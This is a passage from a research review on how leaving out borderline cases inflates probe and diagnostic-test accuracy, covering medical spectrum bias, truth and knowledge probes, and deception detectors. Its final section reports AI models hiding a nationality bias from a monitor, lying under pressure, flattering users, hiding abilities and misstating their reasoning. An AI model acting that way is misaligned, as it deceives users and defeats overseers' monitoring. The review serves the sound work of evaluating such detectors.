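The drawback that Preacher and colleagues stress most is that removing the middle inflates standardised effect sizes, such as correlations and differences measured in standard deviations. They warn against treating these as estimates for the whole population, comparing them with one another or pooling them in a meta-analysis. Preacher adds in a later summary, *Extreme Groups Designs* (2015), that correlations near 0.5 are inflated most, while those near 0 or 1 change little. AUROC is similar to these effect sizes because it depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them.

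Removing the middle normally doesn't change the sign of the relationship. If clear positives score higher than clear negatives, and the relationship runs in one direction throughout, scores also rise with grade in the middle. If the relationship is a straight line, the unstandardised slope doesn't change either. In the normal model, one extra unit of grade adds ρ units of score on average, whichever examples the researcher keeps. But the difference-in-means vector is 45% longer when the researcher keeps only the outer 30% at each end than when they keep every example, so the same steering strength α pushes the model harder.

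A researcher who has kept numerical grades can also undo the inflation. Rearranging the formula for r′ gives

ρ² = r′² / (r′² + u²(1 − r′²))

With r′ = 0.86 and u² = 1.61, the correction gives ρ = 0.80. Such corrections date back to Karl Pearson in 1903, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen anyone apply one in a recent extreme-groups study. The correction requires the spread of grades in the full population, so it can't be used when the dataset was built without borderline examples. It also assumes a linear relationship and equal noise at every grade.

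Data from the two ends cannot test the straight-line assumption. The made-up probes below rate four examples from 0 to 10, and examples with a grade above 5 count as positive.

| Grade | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the straight-line probe | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Score of the step-like probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Score of the non-monotonic probe | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

On grades 1 and 9, the three probes give identical scores and an AUROC of 1. On all four examples, the straight-line probe still has an AUROC of 1, while the other two fall to 0.75 (counting a tie as half). The step-like probe responds only to flagrant cases and gives a mild positive the same score as a negative, so a monitor built on it would miss mild positives. The non-monotonic probe scores the mild negative above the mild positive. It might be detecting something that mild negatives share with flagrant positives,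 such as an alarming word.

Psychology has at least one suspected case of this. Sorrentino and Short, cited by Preacher and colleagues, describe a trait that strongly predicts behaviour at both ends of its scale but has no stable relationship with it in the middle. Preacher and colleagues conclude that nobody should use extreme groups when a curved relationship is a real possibility.

### Are middle scores less reliable?

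Researchers sometimes defend the use of extreme groups on the ground that scores in the middle are less reliable, meaning that a smaller share of their variation reflects real differences between people. Preacher and colleagues tested this idea on a hypothetical questionnaire with 15 yes-or-no items of moderate difficulty. Reliability was 0.42 within the middle half of the population and 0.35 within each outer quarter. When they combined the two outer quarters, it rose to 0.88, higher than the 0.81 for the whole population. Combining the two ends increased the real differences between the people in the sample without making anyone's score more precise.

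Their example is a questionnaire, and a rater who scores the harmfulness of a request may behave differently. It still shows that a rating can be precise while the label derived from it is unreliable. A rating of 5.2 on a ten-point scale can be as precise as a rating of 9.1, but if the boundary between the classes is at 5, a small error can change the first label and not the second. A researcher who analyses the ratings themselves avoids most of the problem.

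Errors in the ratings also make extreme groups less extreme than they look. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people measured twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two measurements. About 81% of those in the top or bottom third the first time were in the same third the second time, and about 37% of those in the middle third moved into one of the extremes. Selecting clear cases by a single noisy rating therefore keeps some borderline cases and discards some clear ones. This makes the inflation smaller than the normal model predicts, because that model selects on the true grade.

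### Spectrum bias in medicine

Diagnostic tests have the same problem as probes, and medical researchers have measured its effects. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of patients, or of the healthy people compared with them. This is usually called spectrum bias. Their two examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both at first, but later became disillusioned.

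Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, reproduce the effect with a simulation much like the normal model above. Each person has a true value, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if it exceeds a threshold. The test measures that value with some error, so it misclassifies mostly people near the threshold. The simulation has two versions, each with 20% of people ill. When the true values follow a single bell curve, the test has a sensitivity of 85% (the share of ill people it detects) and a specificity of 95% (the share of healthy people it clears). When the values form two separate humps with few people in between, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity to 99%. They note that such a population could arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community. A contrast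 set of flagrant and innocuous requests likewise has two separate groups with few cases in between.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also illustrate how this can affect a family doctor, using a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, 10% of whom have one. In a study of hospital patients and unrelated controls, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which would make 78% of the doctor's positive results correct. In a study of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, which would make only 50% correct. A doctor who relied on the first study would prescribe far more unnecessary antibiotics than expected.

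The pattern also appears in real exercise tests for heart disease. The EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition*, part of a guide to reporting diagnostic studies, gives their sensitivity as 39% in patients with one diseased artery, 58% in those with two and 77% in those with three. A study that recruited only patients with three diseased arteries would report almost twice the sensitivity that the test achieves in the mildest cases.

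The blood level of B-type natriuretic peptide, or BNP, rises in heart failure. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett, 2002) describes attempts to use it as a diagnostic test. Researchers at a British hospital compared patients with various heart problems to normal controls and found no overlap in their BNP levels. A Belgian team then separated severe cases from normal controls with very encouraging accuracy. But when another British group tested 126 people whose family doctors suspected heart failure, BNP looked much less promising, and the group concluded that routine measurement was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

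These teams studied different patients with different methods, so the type of patient may not explain the whole decline. Data from emergency departments allow a closer comparison. Maisel and colleagues measured BNP in patients who arrived short of breath and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%. Doctors were unsure of the diagnosis in only about a quarter of these patients. Among patients with an uncertain diagnosis, the same cutoff gave a sensitivity of 88% but a specificity of only 55%.

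### Comparing hundreds of diagnostic studies

Individual examples may be unusual, so researchers have also compared the results of large numbers of diagnostic studies with different designs. They usually measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = (sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If a study design triples that ratio to 48, sensitivity and specificity both appear to be about 87%.

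Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control studies, which recruit patients and controls separately, inflate diagnostic odds ratios (DORs). Their DORs were on average 3.0 times as high as those of studies that tested a normal clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* attributes the difference to patients who are "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and controls who are the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. It gives the same warning about artificial intelligence that reads medical images, because case-control validation leaves out conditions that resemble the disease.

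Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had DORs 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients, which would raise a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to about 90%. Other case-control studies had DORs only 1.1 times as high. This fits the idea that the inflation comes more from missing middle cases than from recruiting two separate groups.

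The estimate of 4.9 is very uncertain. It rests on five studies from two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The two meta-analyses also differed, with severe inflation for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much less for the CAGE questionnaire, a short set of questions about drinking. Lijmer's narrower interval may be too narrow, because that group's statistical method assumed the same effect for every test. For comparison, the good probe in the normal model has a DOR about six times as high on the outer 30% at each end as on the full data, well within the range that Rutjes and colleagues found.

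Less extreme selection had a smaller but better-established effect. Studies that did not enrol eligible patients consecutively had DORs 1.5 times as high as those that did (interval 1.0 to 2.1). Rutjes and colleagues suggest that researchers may have left out complicated patients early in a test's development.

Inflated studies can also affect the reviews that pool them. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. The meta-analyses that mixed designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those that included only clinically relevant patients.

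### When selection has no effect or the opposite one

Some comparisons found no inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* recalculated its results without four studies whose controls had never been suspected of having the disease. The remaining five studies gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, not materially different from the original results. Easy controls mainly raise specificity, which can't rise much in a test that hardly ever gives false positives. But with only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a sizeable change.

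In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024) compared 308 studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders. Among studies of laboratory tests, those with questionable patient selection reported specificity 16.3 percentage points higher than the others but sensitivity 7.6 points lower. Studies of ultrasound and other imaging showed no clear difference. After adjustment for other study features, studies with questionable selection had a slightly lower diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), but the difference could easily have been chance. The checklist behind these ratings covers many faults in patient selection besides leaving out unclear cases, so the result is weak evidence about that particular fault, though it is a good reason not to apply a standard correction factor to every study.

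Selection can also make a test look worse. If researchers exclude the obvious cases, perhaps because confirming the diagnosis would require an invasive procedure, only hard cases remain. Rutjes and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were half as high in studies of patients whom doctors had referred for the test as in studies of patients chosen by their symptoms. Sackett gives an extreme example. Abdominal tenderness, a sign of appendicitis, had a specificity of 89% in primary care but only 16% in hospital, because doctors had tended to refer patients who had the sign, including those without appendicitis. A second monitor that sees only the conversations a first monitor has flagged could look worse for a similar reason, if both respond to the same features.

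*Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and Vandenbroucke, 2005) describes studies of clear cases as useful early in the investigation of a test, when the question is whether it responds to the disease at all. Sackett adds that such studies are quick and fairly cheap, and that if a test cannot separate severe cases from healthy people, there is no need for a harder trial. By that standard, a contrast set of clear examples is a sensible first test of a probe. The counterpart of the 126 patients with suspected heart failure would be a sample of real requests.

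## Truth and knowledge probes: statements that are neither true nor false, or only partly known

Researchers train truth probes on labelled statements, and from the start they chose ones whose labels nobody would dispute. Since 2024, some have asked how these probes respond to statements the model has no information about, or to questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

### How researchers chose the statements

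Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small classifier on activations to output the probability that a statement is true. Half of their test sentences were true and half false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they made these sentences. For five topics, including cities and chemical elements, they took true statements from reliable sources and created false ones by replacing part of a true one. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote both kinds and two people checked them. No step in this procedure produces statements that are neither true nor false.

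Marks and Tegmark said they chose statements that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous". They also tested their probes on three sets from earlier work, whose statements are sometimes controversial or badly formed but still have only two labels. In one of these sets, compiled by Stephen Casper and colleagues, raters could mark a claim as neither true nor false, but the version used for the probes contains only claims that the raters agreed were true or agreed were false.

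*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) filtered Azaria and Mitchell's statements by model confidence, keeping only those that a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7b-chat, labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85. The study examined what a larger model does when told to lie, which is different from whether a statement is false, so it made sense to use only facts the larger model almost certainly knew.

FEVER is a collection of claims that people checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. About a quarter of the training claims have the third label. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) also left these claims out, "to preserve binary clarity", and reported AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 for linear probes on three models. The claims had no true or false label to test the probes against, but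 leaving them out means the AUROCs don't show how the probes would score them.

### Statements about cities that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class, "neither," to the data. They define the classes by how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement. A statement is true for the model if that support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and "neither" if both are below the threshold. The third class therefore includes statements about things the model has only partly learned as well as things it has never encountered.

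They built three datasets, with roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in each.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Share neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 24% | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 14% | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
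| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | 41% | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly what text they used, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that no text should contain. For cities, they broke real names into three-letter sequences, counted which sequences follow which, and generated 500 new names with the same statistics. They removed names that matched an entry in a geographical database, leaving 310. They then removed names that a web search showed to be within a letter or two of a real city's name, leaving 219.

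The real statements are as clear-cut as those in earlier studies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only simple relations between two things so that each statement would have "an unambiguous, verifiable truth value". They also left out cities with fewer than 30,000 people, and drugs and diseases whose names never appear in several large text collections. These exclusions probably removed many facts that a model would have only partly learned.

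### Letting a two-class probe abstain

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of the probes were trained only on true and false statements. One used the difference in means and another supervised principal component analysis. The third was TTPD, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler introduced in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). It finds one direction for truth and another for whether a statement contains a negation, then classifies statements by their position along both.

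A two-class probe has no output for "neither", so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added one with conformal prediction, a method that turns a score into a set of plausible labels. It needs some labelled statements that the probe did not train on, called the calibration set. Define a statement's margin for a label as the probe's score if the label is "true" and minus the score if it is "false". A large margin means that the probe firmly agrees with the label. For a new statement, the method tries each label in turn and computes

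p = (1 + number of calibration statements whose margin is no larger) / (1 + number of calibration statements)

A label enters the set if its p-value is above 0.1. If new statements resemble the calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a statement as "neither" if its set was empty or contained both labels.

Suppose there are 19 calibration statements. A new statement gets a label only if at least two calibration statements have margins no larger than the new statement's margin for that label, because (1 + 2)/20 is 0.15 and (1 + 1)/20 is only 0.1. If the second-smallest calibration margin is 0.4, a new statement with a score of 2 gets only the label "true", and one with a score of 0.1 gets no label. A weaker probe might put some calibration statements on the wrong side, making the second-smallest margin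 −0.3. A new statement with a score of 0.1 would then get both labels.

Either way, the probe abstains only near the middle of its scale. Any statement with an extreme score gets a single label, however strange it is. The method can therefore detect invented cities only if the probe scores them close to zero, and nothing in its training makes that likely.

The table below shows how the difference-in-means probe labelled city statements in four of the models, using the last token's activation. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares, assuming the test set has the same mix of classes as the full dataset.

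| Model | Invented cities labelled true | Labelled false | Labelled neither | Accuracy on real cities | Accuracy on all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 62% | 24% | 14% | 91% | 72% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21% | 48% | 30% | 91% | 76% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama | 34% | 23% | 42% | 90% | 79% |

Here the effect of leaving out a class has been measured directly. A probe that classifies 91% of statements about real cities correctly scores between 72% and 79% when invented cities are included. The size of the drop depends on the share of invented cities in the test, which was set arbitrarily at a quarter. The individual errors are more informative. The probe classifies most statements about invented cities as true in one model and as false in another, so no simple correction, such as a stricter threshold for "true", would work for all models.

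Results were also mixed when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly. Given a list of options, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B chose "neither" for 71% of the statements about invented cities, while the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B called 84% of them false.

### A probe trained on all three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also designed their own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). It also deals with the problem that nobody knows in advance which token carries the information about truth. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia" cannot be judged true or false before the word "Latvia". The method therefore treats all the tokens of a statement as a "bag" with one label.

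Training a detector for true statements takes three steps. The first fits a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes. Every token from a statement that is not true should fall on the negative side. For a true statement with L tokens, only the average token score has to reach (2 − L)/L, which is the average when one token scores +1 and the rest score −1. With ten tokens, that is −0.8. The second step relabels the tokens of the true statements. The highest-scoring tokens become positive if they belong to the part that completes the claim, and all other tokens become negative. The third step fits an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained similar detectors for "false" and "neither", combined the three into one set of probabilities, and used conformal prediction to let the probe abstain.

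The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Over all test statements, sAwMIL's coefficient averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words. The difference-in-means probe averaged 0.68, 0.55 and about 0.4.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the third label, not from the treatment of tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained an ordinary three-class SVM on the last token alone, and it averaged 0.97, 0.82 and 0.89. Researchers who have examples of "neither" can apparently get most of the benefit by adding them to a standard probe's training data.

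The study's test of transfer between subjects also shows how excluding statements can affect a comparison. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two. Unlike the SVM, sAwMIL could abstain, and they published its results both for all statements and for only those on which it did not abstain.

| Trained on | SVM, all statements | sAwMIL, all statements | sAwMIL, without abstentions |
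|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medical Indications | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word Definitions | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Dropping the statements on which sAwMIL abstained raises its score by 0.05 to 0.19. Comparing the last column with the SVM's scores makes sAwMIL look far better at transfer. When both are scored on the same statements, sAwMIL leads by 0.02 to 0.04, and the SVM's averages have standard errors of about 0.02. It is sensible for a probe to abstain, but its score then has to be read together with the share of statements it left unlabeled.

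sAwMIL has a much clearer advantage when any token in a sentence may decide the label. The SVM's transfer scores then fall to 0.24, 0.37 and 0.40, while those of sAwMIL without abstentions stay the same to two decimal places. This would matter for running text, in which nobody has marked where each claim ends.

### Are true and false opposite directions?

A difference-in-means probe has one direction, with true at one end and false at the other. sAwMIL has a separate direction for each, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the two are not opposites. One measure of this is effective rank, which for two directions of equal length is 1 if they lie on the same line and 2 if they are at right angles. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the three-class SVM. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that language models do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

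However, the training labels alone could produce such a result. If the average activations for true, false and neither form an equilateral triangle, the direction that separates "true" from the other two classes is 120 degrees from the direction that separates "false" from the other two. Effective rank is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, which is 1.93 for these two directions. If statements about invented things lay exactly halfway between true and false ones, the two directions would be opposite and the effective rank would be 1.

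The finding is thus good evidence that these models do not place unfamiliar names halfway between true and false, but weaker evidence about how truth and falsehood are related when every name is familiar. sAwMIL also learns to separate the end of a claim from ordinary tokens such as "the city of". The "true" and "false" directions may share a component for this, which would make them less opposed.

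### What happens when the directions are used for steering

To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave it the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". They moved the last token's activation along the probe's direction, first one way and then the other, and recorded how the log-probability of the correct ending changed. A large push can disturb every possible ending, so they did the same for a random ending of equal length and subtracted the result:

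effect = (change in correct ending, + minus −) − (change in random ending, + minus −)

Suppose the positive push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and the negative push lowers it by 0.4, a difference of 1.0. If the difference for the random ending is 0.3, the effect is 0.7. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided each effect by the leftover variation in the data, took the absolute value, and pooled the results across 48 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows results for the larger of the two pushes they tried.

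| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Three-class SVM, "true" | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

TTPD did about as well as sAwMIL, although it learned only from true and false statements. Researchers can therefore use only such statements to find a direction that influences a model's output, even if the corresponding probe mislabels statements that are neither. The figures are absolute values, so they measure how strongly a direction influences the output but not whether it makes the correct ending more or less likely.

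The difference in means gave a weak result here, but Marks and Tegmark found it the most effective of their directions. Their experiment changed how a model labelled finished statements, whereas this one changed how a model finished them. Neither provides much evidence about unclear cases. The effect can only be calculated for statements with a correct ending, which a sentence about an invented city doesn't have.

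### What invented names leave untested

The Trilemma study shows that a probe trained on two classes can confidently mislabel a third. But its third class is unusual because the sentences contain unfamiliar names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe could recognise such sentences by their names without representing anything about truth. This explanation is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues found SAE features that respond to whether a model recognises a name.

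There are three other kinds of unclear statement. "Free will exists" contains only familiar words, and a model's training data includes many arguments on both sides. "Tomatoes are vegetables" is true in some contexts and false in others. A statement about a real but obscure city may have some support in the training data, but too little for a reliable answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using facts that became known only after a model's training ended, or texts in which people express uncertainty.

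One of their examples, "The city of Bissau is in Congo", is about a real city that may be missing from a model's training data. To separate such gaps in knowledge from faults in the probe, a researcher needs to measure which facts the model has learned.

### Knowledge comes in degrees

A model writes by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. If asked ten times what year a minor composer was born, it might give the correct year seven times. Whether it "knows" the year depends on how many correct answers the researcher requires, and rewording the question may change the count.

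When each question is sampled only a few times, keeping only the questions that a model always or never answers correctly still leaves partly known facts in the groups. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get ten out of ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so many imperfectly known facts will count as fully known.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the cut in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". With k correct answers out of n, the loss for a prediction p is

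−k·log p − (n − k)·log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = k/n, here two thirds. This training rewards a prediction in the middle whenever the middle is right, whereas the method of Burns and colleagues penalises it. The predictions carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the probabilities were less accurate there.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used four levels in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They put each question to the model with several different sets of worked examples in front of it. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was correct every time, and "maybe known" if it was correct only some of the time. It was "weakly known" if the most likely answer was always wrong but random sampling sometimes produced the right one, and "unknown" if neither ever did. They then trained models further on facts from one level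 at a time. The "maybe known" facts gave the best results overall, better than the "highly known" ones. A study that had kept only the two ends would have missed the most useful group. (This was training of a whole model, so the result may not hold for a probe.)

Researchers can also measure how much a model's answers vary without knowing which are correct. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers by meaning and computing

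H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. They kept questions with middling entropy but divided the scale into "high" and "low" at the point that makes each group as uniform as possible. If that point were 0.65, a seven-to-three split between two answers would get the same label as complete agreement, and a five-to-five split would get the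 same label as ten different answers. The probe's AUROC counts misranking two questions with nearly the same entropy, one on each side of the cutoff, as heavily as misranking two at opposite extremes. Correlating the probe's output with the entropy itself would avoid this.

### Testing correctness probes on questions with mixed answers

A correctness probe estimates whether an answer is right. It can get a high AUROC by recognising easy questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions. The model always answers 40 of them correctly, always gets another 40 wrong, and gets half of its answers right on the remaining 20. That makes 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, which form 250,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

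A probe could give every answer to a question the same score, equal to the model's success rate on that question. It would rank every pair correctly except the 10,000 in which both answers come from the mixed questions. Those are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC would be 245,000/250,000, or 0.98. If the researcher drops the mixed questions, the AUROC rises to 1. On the mixed questions alone it is 0.5, and these are the only questions where a user would need help telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

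Test sets that pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer remove this shortcut, because the question is the same for both. Aiersilan used such pairs for three of four test sets. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 or more, while methods that sample several answers and measure their agreement stayed close to 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the sampling methods' low scores to the test design, because these methods use only the question and so can't distinguish between its two answers. But the benchmarks supplied the answers, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would judge the models' own mistakes.

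In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues sampled 30 model answers per question and grouped the questions by patterns in the answers, such as mostly correct, mostly the same wrong answer, or many different answers. They then used a probe to choose one of the 30 answers. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer. A single accuracy figure for all questions would have hidden this difference.

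*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores knowledge separately for each question. It pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one and measures the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. This is an AUROC calculated within a single question, so easy questions can't inflate it, and it gives each question a degree of knowledge between 0 and 1. Across three models, probes on the activations showed on average 40% more knowledge than scores based on the models' outputs. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A question the model never answers correctly may therefore be classed as "unknown" even though the model has some information about the answer.

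## Deception probes: unclear lies, role play and disputed labels

Deception has more borderline cases than truth does. A model can say something false by mistake, so a deception label requires a contrary belief and an intent to mislead as well as a false or misleading statement. Each of these can be unclear. An answer may be technically true but leave the wrong impression, and a model may only partly know the fact in question. Its reason for giving an answer is usually even harder to establish.

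### Reflex, role play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. They describe three kinds of case that look like strategic deception but may not be.

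A model may mislead out of habit, without planning to. One model was trained with rewards to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation, for instance by telling it that nobody is monitoring the summaries, and see whether it then writes them differently.

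A model may also be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that they are, but it also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

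Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. A researcher who had first recorded it calling itself Gemini would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief. With MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

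Researchers can avoid these doubts by testing only on clear lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one such test in Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. The system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) tells the model to deceive. The model's reply counts as a lie if it gives the wrong answer about a statement that the model otherwise judges correctly. These labels are fairly reliable, but people want detectors for models that deceive without being told to. Researchers can also keep only the cases in which the model writes out a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues object that a detector could pass such a test by recognising written plans and still miss deception that the model never writes down.

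Unprompted deception in realistic work would make the best test, but its labels are the most open to dispute, and there is no definitive way to check a model's intent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute also point out in *Did you lie?* that researchers can show a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way of detecting the lie. Tests therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect in any setting.

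### Who decides what counts as a lie

Specialists disagree about how to label some responses. The labels in DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting pressures, originally came from a judge model, so two deception researchers labelled 600 scenarios by hand for *DECOR* (2026). They agreed on 96.7% of responses about the economy but only 78.3% of those about education. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 for the economy and 0.55 for education.

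Judge models' labels depend on how researchers word the question. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the judge labeled 39.0% of one model's responses as deceptive under one version of its instructions and 47.0% under another. Across three models, the two versions produced different labels for 81 responses. A human annotator agreed with one version on 55 of these, with the other on 24, and with neither on 2.

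It can also be unclear whether an answer is wrong. In another Liars' Bench setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly when the wording is neutral but incorrectly when the wording suggests harm. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer key for one model's responses. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The second model makes mistakes too, but if it is often right, many of the disputed "lies" were correct answers.

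Some researchers keep unclear responses but count them as honest. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told their judge to label a response non-deceptive when the evidence was insufficient. They asked each model how likely its own answer was to be correct and treated a low figure as a sign of deception. This method reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for a false answer, and up to 0.89 when the model deceived without such a request. If the method flagged a response that was deceptive but had been labelled non-deceptive for lack of evidence, that would count as a false alarm, so the 0.89 figure depends partly on the judge's rule.

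### Lie detectors trained on cleaned labels

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings the models contradicted facts they had stated earlier. In others they hid an ability, agreed with a mistaken user or gave a false account of their reasoning.

The basic procedure had two steps. They asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, it became a candidate lie. GPT-5 then judged the candidates with full information about the correct answer, in order to remove borderline cases. About 25% of the labels changed. (This is the share of labels that changed, not the share of examples removed.)

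The changes were concentrated in sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's opinion. The original rule counted any switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a hint from the user can also make the model change its answer at random, towards or away from the user's, and the rule counted only the switches towards it. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own, 46% of labels were unstable.

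The judge's labels are also an uncertain standard. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with those of one human annotator on ten or fewer examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy. They also instructed the judge not to infer intent, so its labels mainly record whether a response conflicts with the evidence, which is only part of what makes a response deceptive.

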